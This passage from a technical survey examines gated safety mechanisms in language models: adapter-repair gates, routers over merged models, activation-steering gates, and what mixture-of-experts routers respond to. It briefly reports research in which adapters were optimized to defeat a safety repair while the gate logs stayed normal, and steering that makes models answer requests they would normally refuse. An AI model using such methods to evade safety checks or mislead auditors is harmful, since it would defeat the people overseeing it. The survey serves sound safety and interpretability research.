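Across 1,568 tensors from four fields, the gate's output g had a correlation of 0.846 with this need, and so accounted for about 72% of its variation. The correlation between g and layer position was only −0.094, so the gate did not simply learn to correct later layers more.

The result is impressive, but "never saw" applies only to the gate's inputs. The training loss penalized the distance between W_c and W_s, so training pushed the gate toward something close to the need. The correlation is stronger evidence if the tensors came from adapters outside the gate's training set. The sample is also small. The 1,568 tensors amount to only four adapters, because an adapter for this model has 196 modules with two matrices each. Down-projection matrices had both the highest need (0.967, compared with 0.73 to 0.80 for the other types) and the highest average gate value,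 so part of the correlation may come from the gate responding to the type of matrix. Calculating the correlation within each type would show how much.

Another problem is that the need measures distance between weights rather than safety. When the researchers compared translation networks, the size of a change had no reliable relationship with attack success once they accounted for its direction. They also optimized adapters to cancel the repair, and the gate's output barely moved on the modules they checked. In a full attack on one adapter, the repaired model answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% without the attack. A record of gate values could therefore look normal for an adapter that the system had failed to make safe.

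### Comparing a router with a prompt-blind baseline

A router can also produce a varied and plausible log even when using the prompt doesn't improve its choices. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PaSM* for routers that choose among merged models. Each merge mixes a model with its reasoning-trained variant in some proportion. These are not value adapters, but the method would work for them too.

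The comparison starts from the fixed merge, the single option that does best on training data for a given user's priorities. Let Δ be a router's average gain over it. Tian and colleagues split the gain into two parts:

Δ = S + I

S = Σₐ P(a) Ū(a) − Ū(a_fix)

P(a) is how often the router picks option a, Ū(a) is that option's average score over all prompts, and a_fix is the fixed merge. S, the choice cost, is the gain or loss from picking options at random with the router's frequencies, regardless of the prompt. The remainder I, the information term, is what the router adds by matching options to prompts.

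For instance, suppose the fixed merge answers 70% of questions correctly and another merge answers 60%. A router that uses the second merge for 40% of questions has a prompt-blind baseline of 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66%, so S is −4 points. If the router scores 69%, I is +3 points. Matching merges to prompts has improved its score, but it is still 1 point below using the fixed merge for every question.

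Tian and colleagues tested six routers on four pairs of models. They adapted four from published methods called Mediator, WEMoE, BD-Merging and H³Fusion. The other two choose between the original model and its variant, using either the most similar training prompts (nearest neighbor) or logistic regression. The table gives S, I and their sum Δ in percentage points:

| Router | Truthfulness: S | Truthfulness: I | Truthfulness: Δ | Safety: S | Safety: I | Safety: Δ |
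|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | −2.05 | +0.34 | −1.71 | −6.34 | −0.06 | −6.40 |
| Mediator | −10.12 | +1.78 | −8.34 | −1.68 | +1.20 | −0.48 |
| WEMoE | −8.60 | +0.02 | −8.58 | −0.66 | +0.17 | −0.49 |
| H³Fusion | −9.78 | +0.90 | −8.88 | −0.60 | +0.05 | −0.55 |
| BD-Merging | −9.60 | +0.04 | −9.56 | −0.84 | −0.15 | −0.99 |
| Logistic regression | −30.87 | +2.06 | −28.81 | −20.00 | −0.30 | −20.30 |

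Every router scores below the fixed merge on both measures. Picking the best option for each prompt in hindsight would have beaten the best fixed merge for each objective by 15 points on average, so good routing could have helped a lot. But the four adapted routers sent between 79% and 92% of the truthfulness questions to one option, which was weaker than the fixed merge. For WEMoE and BD-Merging, the information term on truthfulness is close to zero, so their choices were hardly better than random picks with the same frequencies.

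These results may not carry over to value adapters. Merges of the same two models tend to fail on the same questions, and Tian and colleagues estimate that each set of 34 to 46 options varied only as much as two to five independent models would. They also cite earlier work in which routing beat merging for LoRA adapters trained on different tasks. The adapted routers also lack some parts of the original methods. When the researchers ran the original WEMoE on one pair of models, it scored 1.34 points higher than the fixed merge, though the 95% interval ran from −0.82 to +3.52.

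Their own system uses the fixed merge by default. It uses a router only if the lower 95% confidence bound on that router's gain on held-out questions is above zero. Under this rule, the four adapted routers score about the same as the fixed merge, mostly because the system stops using them. With a larger pool of routers, the system beat the fixed merge by 0.57 points for users who put more than half their weight on safety. Each response comes with a record of the merge used, the default, and, if a router made the choice, that router's measured gain. The measured gain is evidence that overriding the default was worthwhile, which a list of coefficients does not provide.

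The same comparison would suit the harm-mitigation router of Campbell and colleagues. The prompt-blind version would send each harmful draft to a random corrector, choosing each corrector as often as the router does. If judges rated the random corrections as highly as the routed ones, the router's accuracy at identifying harms would make no difference to what users receive.

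## Gates that decide when a steering vector is applied

A steering vector changes the model's hidden state while the model runs and, unlike an adapter, leaves the weights alone, so a developer can add, scale or drop it from one token to the next.

### How a steering vector is built

Developers collect examples of the behavior they want (the target set) and of the behavior they want to avoid (the source set). They run the model on both, record the hidden states at some layer, and subtract one average from the other:

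v = μ_target − μ_source

During generation, the system adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state:

h ← h + αv

*AlphaSteer* (2025) describes computing a refusal vector from the model's hidden states at the last token of each prompt. The vector is the average over prompts the model refuses minus the average over prompts it answers. If those averages are (2, 1, 5) and (0, 1, 4) on three dimensions, the vector is (2, 0, 1). Anything equally common in both sets cancels out, but if the refused prompts also mention drugs more often, the vector will partly point toward drugs.

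With a constant steering strength α, every token gets the same push, including tokens that don't need it. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) added a refusal vector to a small Qwen model, which then declined to name two countries that use the euro. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) steered a model away from bananas, a stand-in for toxic content, and a story that began "Once upon a time" turned into a remark about creating an instance of a "User" class in a computer program.

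Constant steering also harms performance on ordinary tests. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 74.6% without steering, 62.9% with constant steering toward a single attribute, and 72.1% when a gate set the steering strength.

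### A threshold and a dial

Lee and colleagues' method, conditional activation steering (CAST), uses a second vector c to test whether v should act. They extract c from contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, as the direction along which the hidden states vary most. The gate takes the hidden state at one layer, computes its cosine similarity with its own projection onto c, and outputs 1 or 0:

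f(h) = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, otherwise 0

h ← h + f(h) αv

A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold θ, and whether the gate fires above or below it. Once the gate fires, the system adds v at every later step.

CAST raised the refusal rate of the model Hermes 2 Pro from 19.3% to 83.3% on 450 harmful prompts that were not used to build the vectors, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on 500 harmless prompts.

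The numbers in a CAST log are easy to misread. In Hermes 2 Pro, the gate fires when the similarity is below 0.048, so a high similarity to the "harmful" vector counts as evidence that the prompt is harmless. The formula also discards the sign, because the similarity between the hidden state h and its projection onto the condition vector c equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c.

The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so a gate could have done well by responding to a collection's style. In a later experiment, Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by paraphrasing the same 1,300 instructions into categories such as legal opinions, health consultations and hate speech. They made models refuse everything outside one category. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, and generally better for categories whose meaning was further from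 the rest. CAST's conditions therefore look more like topic detectors than value detectors, and showing otherwise would require prompts matched by topic.

A threshold also treats a hidden state just above it the same as one far above it. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, uses a linear probe as a dial instead. At each steered layer, the gate takes each token's hidden state and computes the probability that it belongs to the source set:

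q(h) = σ(θ·h + b)

h ← (1 − q(h)) h + q(h) T(h)

Here θ is the probe's weight vector, and T(h) is the fully steered state. If T adds αv, the update is h + q(h)αv, so a probability of 0.9 adds 90% of αv. The researchers trained the probes on 32 toxic sentences and a control set of 32 harmless ones, so that the gate stays near zero when steering isn't needed.

They then compared the methods at similar levels of harm to the model's other abilities. For each method, they picked the strength that gave the least toxic output while lowering accuracy on a broad knowledge test by at most 3% and raising perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by at most 5%. The table gives toxicity in percent. The constant and DSAS columns use the same kind of steering vector.

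| Model | Unsteered | Constant | CAST | DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 25.5 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 18.5 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 29.4 | 14.2 | 11.1 | 9.8 |

DSAS depends on how well the probe separates the two sets. A probe that has learned nothing outputs about 0.5 everywhere, so DSAS steers constantly at half strength. Logged values near 0.5 could therefore mean that the text is ambiguous or that the probe doesn't work.

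### A learned coefficient

The DSAS probe learns to recognize toxic text, but its training never measures how much steering would help. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, train the strength itself. In their method, CLAS, the gate at each layer takes the token's hidden state and outputs a coefficient:

α(h) = w·h + b

h ← h + α(h) d

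The steering direction d has length 1. Training keeps d and the language model fixed and adjusts only w, which the researchers call the sensing vector, and the constant b, so that the steered model assigns a high probability to example answers. Ten prompt-answer pairs per task were enough. Unlike the outputs of CAST and DSAS, the coefficient can be negative, which pushes the hidden state in the direction opposite to d.

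Averaged over 11 tasks on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, CLAS scored 86.5%, compared with 67.7% for DSAS and 65.1% for a constant strength. All three used the same steering directions. The benefit varied widely by task. Averaged over four models, CLAS scored 34 points higher than a constant strength on step-by-step mathematics and 18 points higher on getting models to answer requests they would normally refuse. On refusing toxic requests, it scored 94.5%, compared with 95.0% for a constant strength.

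DSAS looks much weaker in Hsu and colleagues' tests than in those by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, probably because the two groups measured different things. Hsu and colleagues scored success at the intended task, which does not capture the benefit of a gate that mainly protects unrelated prompts. They also suggest that DSAS does worse because it uses one overall strength for every layer.

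CLAS has the opposite weakness. It has no control set, so its gate isn't directly trained to stay near zero on unrelated prompts. When Hsu and colleagues steered models toward or away from refusal and tested them on all 11 tasks, CLAS preserved the models' other abilities only about as well as constant steering did.

Another result affects how to interpret the steering vector. When the researchers replaced d with a random direction, the constant-strength score on the Qwen model fell to 32.0%, but CLAS still reached 72.4%. The algebra suggests why. The update can be written as

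h ← (I + d wᵀ) h + b d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. The product d wᵀ has the same form as a very thin LoRA adapter, with one half fixed and the other learned. The gate can therefore do much of the work that a reader would credit to the steering vector, and a label such as "refusal" on d may explain little of the resulting behavior.

### Splitting the coefficient over features

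A CLAS coefficient is the dot product of a vector w with the hidden state, plus a constant, so it can be split exactly into a contribution from each part of the hidden state and the constant. Suppose a gate controls a refusal vector, and a sparse autoencoder represents the hidden state as a sum of three features. Each feature's weight is the dot product of w with that feature's direction. One user asks "whats the safest way to store bleach" and another asks "how do i make my neighbor fall down the stairs".

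| Feature | Weight | Activation (bleach) | Contribution (bleach) | Activation (stairs) | Contribution (stairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to hurt someone | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Household chemicals | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Informal spelling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Constant b | – | – | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| Coefficient | – | – | 3.7 | – | 2.5 |

The question about bleach gets the stronger push toward refusal, and 81% of its coefficient comes from the chemicals feature, which you couldn't tell from the coefficients alone.

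On a real model, the split has a fourth part, w·e, because sparse autoencoders reconstruct hidden states imperfectly and leave an error e. The four parts still sum exactly to the coefficient, but an analyst can't say what w·e responds to. If w·e is large, the labeled features explain little of the coefficient.

Part of a gate's coefficient can come from steering at earlier layers instead of from the prompt. The residual stream carries the added vector αd from one layer into the next, where it adds α(w′·d) to the coefficient, with w′ as the next layer's sensing vector. An analyst can calculate this part separately because α, w′ and d are all known.

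Gurgurov and colleagues use the same kind of gate and plot its coefficients for every layer and token. The gate's activity is concentrated at particular tokens and layers. Such plots show where a gate acts, and a natural next step would be to split the largest coefficients over features to find out what it responds to.

### Gates on individual dimensions

CAST, DSAS and CLAS all scale the whole vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, argue that this changes more of the hidden state than necessary, because some dimensions carry no information about the behavior and others already have suitable values. They keep the gate from CAST or DSAS, written g(h) below, and add two masks with a 0 or 1 for each dimension:

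h ← h + α g(h) (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The first mask, m_sep, is fixed before deployment. For each dimension, the researchers estimate the probability that a random source example has a higher value than a random target example. A probability of 0.5 means the dimension carries no information. With 700 examples of each kind, the mask keeps dimensions where the probability is below about 0.39 or above 0.61.

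The second mask, m_post, depends on the current token. For each dimension, the method fits one normal distribution to the values on source examples and another to the values on target examples. It steers a dimension only if the current value is more likely under the source distribution. For example, if the means are 2 for toxic text (the source) and 0 for harmless text (the target), with equal spreads, it steers the dimension whenever the value is above 1.

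Under similar limits on lost ability, DSAS reduced the share of toxic continuations by a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from 6.52% to 3.52%. Adding both the fixed and token-dependent masks reduced it to 0.48%, compared with 2.06% with only the fixed mask and 1.26% with only the token-dependent mask. On a smaller Qwen 3 model, the token-dependent mask did better alone (1.86%) than with the fixed one (2.32%).

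The gain comes with a less readable log. The gate makes a yes-or-no choice for each of the hidden state's thousands of dimensions at every token, so there is no single coefficient to split. The direction of the push also changes. If v is (3, −2, 1), one token might receive (3, 0, 0) and the next (0, −2, 1). These pushes are perpendicular, so a label for v describes neither of them well. An analyst could log the fraction of v's squared length that survives the masks, which is 9/14 for the first token and 5/14 for the second. These fractions give a rough indication of strength but don't show which dimensions the system changed, and single dimensions seldom have a meaning that anyone can describe.

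### Gates with memory

The gates so far depend on the current hidden state, apart from CAST's rule that steering continues once it starts. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, add a running record of the response. Their gate, CLABS, works under a budget, which is the share of tokens that the system may steer. At token t, it measures how well the hidden state aligns with the desired behavior, ŝₜ, and compares this with a chosen level s*:

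eₜ = s* − ŝₜ

ēₜ = (1 − β) ēₜ₋₁ + β eₜ

pₜ = p₀ + κₚ eₜ + κᵢ ēₜ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The error eₜ is the current shortfall, and ēₜ is an average of recent shortfalls. β sets how quickly older shortfalls lose weight in that average. κₚ and κᵢ set how strongly the gate responds to eₜ and ēₜ respectively, and p₀ keeps the amount of steering close to the budget. The system then steers the token with probability pₜ.

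The same hidden state can lead to different steering decisions, depending on earlier errors. Suppose p₀ = 0.2, κₚ = 0.1, κᵢ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and the current error is 1. If the response has been on target until now, ēₜ is 0.2 and the probability of steering is 0.36. If the error has been 1 for a long time, ēₜ is 1 and the probability is 0.60.

At the smallest token budgets, CLABS and a simpler gate without memory, which steers tokens below a fixed alignment threshold, both changed behavior two to three times as much as steering the same number of tokens at random. CLABS led mainly when budgets were tight. Steering fewer tokens also preserved text quality. Steering every token of a small Gemma model away from toxicity raised its perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2. With half the tokens steered, perplexity was 23.9 for CLABS, 24.5 for the threshold gate and 30.2 for random steering.

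Memory may matter more for behavior that exists only over time, such as a robot's speed and smoothness. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that a constant steering strength is especially ineffective for such attributes, because the right correction depends on what the robot has already done.

To explain one CLABS decision, an analyst needs the errors from all earlier tokens and the outcome of each random draw. As long as pₜ stays between 0 and 1, it is a sum in which an error from k tokens ago has a weight of κᵢβ(1 − β)ᵏ. But earlier steering had already changed some of the hidden states that produced those errors. Tracing the decision back to the user's prompt therefore requires following the whole response, and a second run on the same prompt may produce different decisions.

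### Steering two attributes at once

A developer may want a model to answer in German and also avoid toxic language. Gurgurov and colleagues give each attribute its own CLAS gate and add both pushes to the same hidden state:

h ← h + α_A(h) d_A + α_B(h) d_B

They begin by training each gate alone. Because such gates can shrink toward zero, they add an anchoring penalty to the usual prediction loss:

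L = L_prediction + λ · mean of (α − α*)²

The mean covers all layers and tokens, and α* is the constant strength that works best for that model. The penalty raised the average score from 81.9% to 86.6% on one Llama model and from 75.3% to 78.6% on another. It also makes the coefficients less informative. It pulls them toward α* even on tokens that need no steering, so a coefficient close to α* may reflect the penalty more than the prompt.

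Gates that work individually can interfere with each other when combined. Suppose the German gate adds 3d_B at one layer, and the next layer's sensing vector for non-toxic language has a dot product of −0.4 with d_B. The coefficient for non-toxic language then drops by 1.2, although the prompt hasn't changed. This can happen even if the two steering directions are perpendicular, because the change depends on the angle between one attribute's sensing vector and the other's steering direction. Gurgurov and colleagues found that the steering directions were nearly perpendicular, yet the separately trained gates combined poorly.

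Their solution is to continue training both gates together, without the penalty, while both pushes are active. They tested 126 pairs of a language and a behavior on nine models, with a score that for most attributes combines success at the attribute with the relevance of the answer:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6% |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 72.4% |
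| Second gate trained with the first one frozen | 78.3% |
| Gates trained together | 82.5% |

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, joint training made the gates apply their vectors more strongly and more often with opposite signs. The average product of the two coefficients' magnitudes rose from 0.080 to 0.459, while the share of cases in which they had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%. A negative coefficient on a refusal gate might therefore be correcting for a side effect of the other vector, and an auditor who logged only that gate could wrongly conclude that the system was discouraging refusals.

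The method also has failures. Single gates scored 15.4% on making answers informal, compared with 48.1% for a constant steering strength, and joint training did not fix this on the Llama model. Steering two attributes with jointly trained gates lowered average accuracy on the knowledge benchmarks from 70.7% to 63.9% across two Llama models, although constant steering lowered it to 41.6%. On questions in seven languages that the gates had not been trained on, the joint gates scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, while plain instructions scored 0.79.

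Most of these combinations also don't conflict, since a model can be non-toxic in any language. The experiments with three attributes add a style, such as humor, to a language and a safety behavior, but none tests two conflicting safety behaviors. Lee and colleagues came closer to testing a real conflict when they combined CAST rules that removed refusals for some categories of prompt with rules that added refusals for others. They found that the added refusals generally became less reliable, which they attribute to conflicts between the two kinds of rule.

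## What the routers inside language models respond to

Developers build a refusal gate to control refusals, so an auditor knows what it is supposed to do. The experts in a mixture-of-experts language model instead acquire whatever roles they have during training. To learn whether an expert is involved in honesty or safety, a researcher has to work out what makes a router select it.

### The gap to the runner-up

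An expert's logit means little by itself, because the layer only compares it with the others. Lasy and colleagues therefore work with the routing margin:

mᵢ = rᵢ − τᵢ

In a layer that selects k experts, rᵢ is the logit of expert i, and τᵢ is the k-th highest logit among the other experts. The layer selects expert i if the margin is positive. For a selected expert, τᵢ is the highest logit among the experts the layer did not select.

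Because the hidden state is a running total, an analyst can split the margin over the earlier parts of the model that contributed to it. Suppose a layer picks one expert per token, and for the word "bleach" it picks expert 17 over expert 5:

| Earlier component | Expert 17 | Expert 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| Attention layers | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Experts in layer 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
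| Experts in layer 2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Total | 3.7 | 3.1 | +0.6 |

The experts in layer 1 supply 81% of expert 17's logit, but they add just as much to expert 5's, so they have no effect on the choice. The token embedding, the model's stored vector for the word itself, affects the choice most. Without it, expert 17's logit would be 0.1 below expert 5's, and the router would choose expert 5 instead. The experts in layer 2 lower both logits, but they lower expert 5's more.

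Comparing the logits of only the top two experts can miss a third expert that overtakes both. Suppose a layer picks expert 17, with expert 5 as the runner-up. Expert 8 has a logit of 2.5, which includes −2.0 from the experts in layer 2. Removing the output of the layer 2 experts raises the logits to 4.5 for expert 8, 4.3 for expert 17 and 4.1 for expert 5. Expert 17 still beats expert 5, but the layer now picks expert 8.

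Models also normalize the running total before it reaches the router, dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing a component changes this divisor, which rescales every logit by the same factor. This rescaling can't reorder the experts unless the router also adds a fixed bias to each logit.

### Tracing a choice through earlier layers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, turned this kind of split into a general method. They write the logit of an expert as

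rᵢ = wᵢ · N(e) + Σ wᵢ · N(a_c) + Σ wᵢ · N(m_c)

where wᵢ is the expert's row in the router matrix, e is the token embedding, and a_c and m_c are the outputs of the attention and MoE steps in each earlier layer c. N is the normalization, with the divisor held at its original value for every part.

Each term splits further. An attention output is a sum over heads, and each head's output is a sum over the tokens it copies information from. An MoE output is a sum over the selected experts. In the example, the +0.4 from layer 2 might be +0.5 from one expert and −0.1 from another. To find out why layer 2 selected the first expert, an analyst can repeat the calculation at that layer's router.

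Li and colleagues summarize how much a component matters by taking the variance of its contributions across all the experts in the receiving layer. A component that adds the same amount to every logit has a variance of zero and no influence on selection. This measure is cruder than the margin, since a component can have a high variance because it pushes down experts that were never close to selection.

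They applied the method to four open models, using the first 32 tokens of ordinary web texts. The word itself strongly influences routing in the first two MoE layers, but this influence then fades quickly. It depends partly on grammar, since embeddings of words with the same part of speech contribute similarly, most clearly for function words such as "the" and "of". After the first few layers, the outputs of earlier experts usually influence routing more than the outputs of attention do.

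Much of this influence comes from very few experts. OLMoE has 16 layers and selects eight of 64 experts in each. Its expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 (counting layers from zero) affect routing many layers later. The influence of an expert in layer 2 keeps growing until the final layer. Output size is part of the reason, because doubling the length of a component's output quadruples its variance. Earlier research had already noted some of the influential experts for their extremely large outputs.

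To test expert 9, Li and colleagues set the contribution of each layer-1 expert to zero in turn and measured how many places the top eight experts moved in the rankings at layers 5, 10 and 15. Removing expert 9's contribution moved them far more than removing any other expert's. A further ablation showed that expert 9 controls whether expert 14 in layer 4 becomes active, and that the two have a large effect on later routing only together.

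This means that a late routing choice may have little direct connection to the user's words. An auditor has to trace it back through other experts, which are identified only by number.

### RouterInterp step by step

RouterInterp, the method of Lasy and colleagues, splits the hidden state into sparse autoencoder features instead, because people can often describe what a feature responds to. Its first step is to choose the features that matter for each expert. For feature f and expert i, the estimated effect of ablating the feature is

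c = z (d · ∇mᵢ)

where z is the feature's activation, d is its direction, and ∇mᵢ is the gradient of the routing margin with respect to the hidden state. If z is 2.0 and the dot product is 0.3, removing the feature should lower the margin by about 0.6, enough to drop an expert whose margin is 0.4. This is an estimate, partly because removing a feature may also change which expert is the runner-up.

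Some features support an expert on nearly every token, so they explain little about when the layer selects it. The scoring method therefore sets negative effects to zero, then takes a feature's average effect on tokens sent to the expert and subtracts its average effect on other tokens. A feature with averages of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.1, while one with averages of 0.3 and 0 scores 0.3. The method assigns each feature to at most one expert and keeps the 45 highest-scoring features for each expert.

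A simpler approach is to pick the features whose directions are closest to the expert's row in the router matrix. In the researchers' comparison, this did clearly worse with few features. Closeness to one row ignores how often a feature is active and how much it raises the competing experts' scores.

In the second step, the researchers collect two sets of passages for each chosen feature. The feature is active in both sets, but the layer selects the expert only in the first. In the third step, Claude Sonnet 5 compares the two sets for all 45 features and writes one description of when the layer selects the expert, merging features that follow the same pattern.

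GPT-5.6 Luna tests the description on 100 new passages that have some tokens highlighted. The highlighted tokens went to the expert in 15 of these passages, while no token in the other 85 did. GPT-5.6 Luna judges which passages fit the description, and the F1 score of its judgments is the explanation score.

### How well features and descriptions predict routing

Lasy and colleagues first trained a linear probe for each expert to predict its selection from the features active on a token, without using descriptions of those features. At layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the probes reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over experts) of 0.73. Predictions based on how often each token goes to each expert scored 0.30. Probes trained on the strongest individual dimensions of the hidden state, with the same number of active entries, scored 0.59.

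Scores ranged from 0.79 at layer 20 to 0.44 at layer 16, where the autoencoder reconstructs hidden states worst. The probes on individual dimensions did better there, at 0.56. Routing also depends on many features at once. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature on each token, the layer-12 score fell from 0.73 to 0.19.

Describing the features in words loses a good deal of information. Averaged over five layers of gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp's explanations scored 0.49, while lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30. When a language model wrote descriptions from each expert's passages without grouping them by feature, the descriptions scored 0.42. On OLMoE, RouterInterp scored 0.60 and the token lists scored 0.34.

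An F1 of 0.49 is well above the 0.26 from answering "yes" every time, but it still reflects many errors. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall was 0.64, so out of 100 passages, the scorer would find about 10 of the 15 that belong to the expert and wrongly flag about 11 others. The scorer itself seems adequate because it agreed with human raters on 86% of 150 examples, and the raters agreed with each other on 81%.

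### Unrelated features in one expert

The descriptions often list unrelated kinds of text. Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b receives words for injuries, such as "bruised", along with code and scientific notation, the last syllables of brand names, and the names of electronic components such as diodes. Another expert receives both C++ directives and the names of spices.

To measure this spread, Lasy and colleagues took each expert's 20 most predictive features, wrote a description of every feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled one coherent domain, its features would all fall into one cluster. Features drawn at random from 50 equal clusters would cover

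50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters on average. The experts covered 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

The researchers call this superposed specialization, where an expert specializes in a collection of largely unrelated patterns. They suggest two causes. Patterns that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much, and load balancing may push tokens on the same subject toward different experts, especially if each training batch covers few subjects.

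The result rules out one topic per expert, at least for these layers, but where the experts fall between 1 and 16.6 is less certain. Real clusters differ in size, so random features would cover fewer of them, which puts the experts closer to chance. But a broad domain such as medicine may span several clusters, so an expert for medicine would look more scattered than it is.

### The case for task specialists

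Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*, where they argue that experts perform narrow tasks that a short label can capture. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B deals with the administrative geography of Iran.

One method for labeling an expert starts by finding the tokens on which it changes the residual stream most, measured by its routing weight times the length of its output. A language model receives the 20 passages with the highest peaks in this measure, along with the words that the expert makes more likely at those peaks, and writes a one-sentence label. A second step tests the label on ten passages where the expert was active and ten where other experts were. For most experts in the three models tested, the labels had F1 scores above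 0.8.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict what experts do in new sentences. For example, an expert labeled for phrases like "the elephant in the room" should run on the second "the" and make "room" more likely. They wrote 20 sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the target word in its layer or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it went unselected 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels predict when an expert is selected. The top-eight result adds less evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer and the others contribute nothing.

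Their evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains has a similar weakness. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words that each expert promotes deviate from the average for its layer. In late layers, the deviation was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But merging clusters can only reduce this kind of deviation, so finer clusters would give higher values even if the experts specialized in broad domains.

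### Why the two studies disagree

The two groups tested their descriptions on different passages. Herbst and colleagues used passages where the expert has the greatest effect, and half of their test set was positive. Lasy and colleagues sampled from everything the expert receives, and told their scorer to reject matches based only on a shared word or topic. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67 on the first test and 0.26 on the second.

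Lasy and colleagues ran the other group's method under their own rules, and it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. The labels for 19% of the OLMoE experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

Both findings can be true of the same expert. It might have its largest effects when closing LaTeX brackets and also process a hundred other patterns with smaller effects. A label based on the largest effects would then be accurate but incomplete, much like a description of a reward-model expert based on its top ten contributions. This matters for an audit because disabling the expert disables all of its functions, including those the label leaves out.

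Researchers can also study an expert's functions by giving each expert its own small set of features. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained 128 small autoencoders for the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Together, the autoencoders explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. The same number of features, grouped by whether an expert ranked first, second and so on for a token, explained 48.1%. When Bistras and Johnson shuffled which autoencoder belonged to which expert, the figure fell to 38.7%.

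Knowing which expert is active therefore helps predict its output. This is partly due to the architecture, since each expert's output can span at most 704 of the layer's 2,816 dimensions. Bistras and Johnson have not tested whether people can understand the features, so the study doesn't show whether an expert's functions are related.

### Specialization as a by-product of geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, question whether specialization needs an explanation of its own. (This is a different group from the two behind the reward models.) Their argument starts from the router's linearity. For a router matrix W and any two hidden states,

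‖W h₁ − W h₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Tokens with similar hidden states must therefore have similar logits, and usually the same experts. The researchers prove a tighter version that uses only the directions in which hidden states vary most. Mathematics and news articles go to different experts, on this account, because the model already represents them differently.

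The inequality means that similar hidden states are enough for similar routing, but they aren't required for it. W maps some differences between hidden states to zero, so very different tokens can have the same logits. Many such pairs occur in the five models examined.

Several of their experiments show that routing can be a poor match for what a person would call the content of a text. In one, they ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together covered 80% of the routing. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model, so the writer's style seems to matter as much as the problem.

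The experts used during the prompt also poorly predicted those used during the response. In one instruction-tuned model, pairs of related requests used nearly the same experts while the model processed the prompt. Once it began to answer, the similarity held for some pairs and dropped sharply for others.

In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, even unrelated prompts can use almost the same experts, as an exam question and an article about the history of Wimbledon did. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers barely affected the model's predictions on prompts, but made its predictions considerably worse when the text included a response. Wang and colleagues suspect that these layers are already preparing the fixed opening of the model's answer. They did not see this overlap in an instruction-tuned model that doesn't produce a reasoning trace.

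Specialization can be meaningful even if it is a by-product. If the hidden states distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the router's choices may well reflect that distinction. On this account, though, explaining the routing requires explaining the hidden states.

### How routers and experts develop together

The geometry account explains little about what experts do with the tokens they receive. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) found that training links the router's weights for an expert to the expert's own weights. An expert's logit is wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is the expert's row in the router and h is the token's hidden state, so the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of h. The expert's first step also multiplies h by a matrix, so the gradient for each row of that matrix is a multiple of h. Over many tokens, the router's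 row and the expert's rows both become weighted sums of the hidden states that the expert has received, but the weights in those sums differ, so the rows do not become identical.

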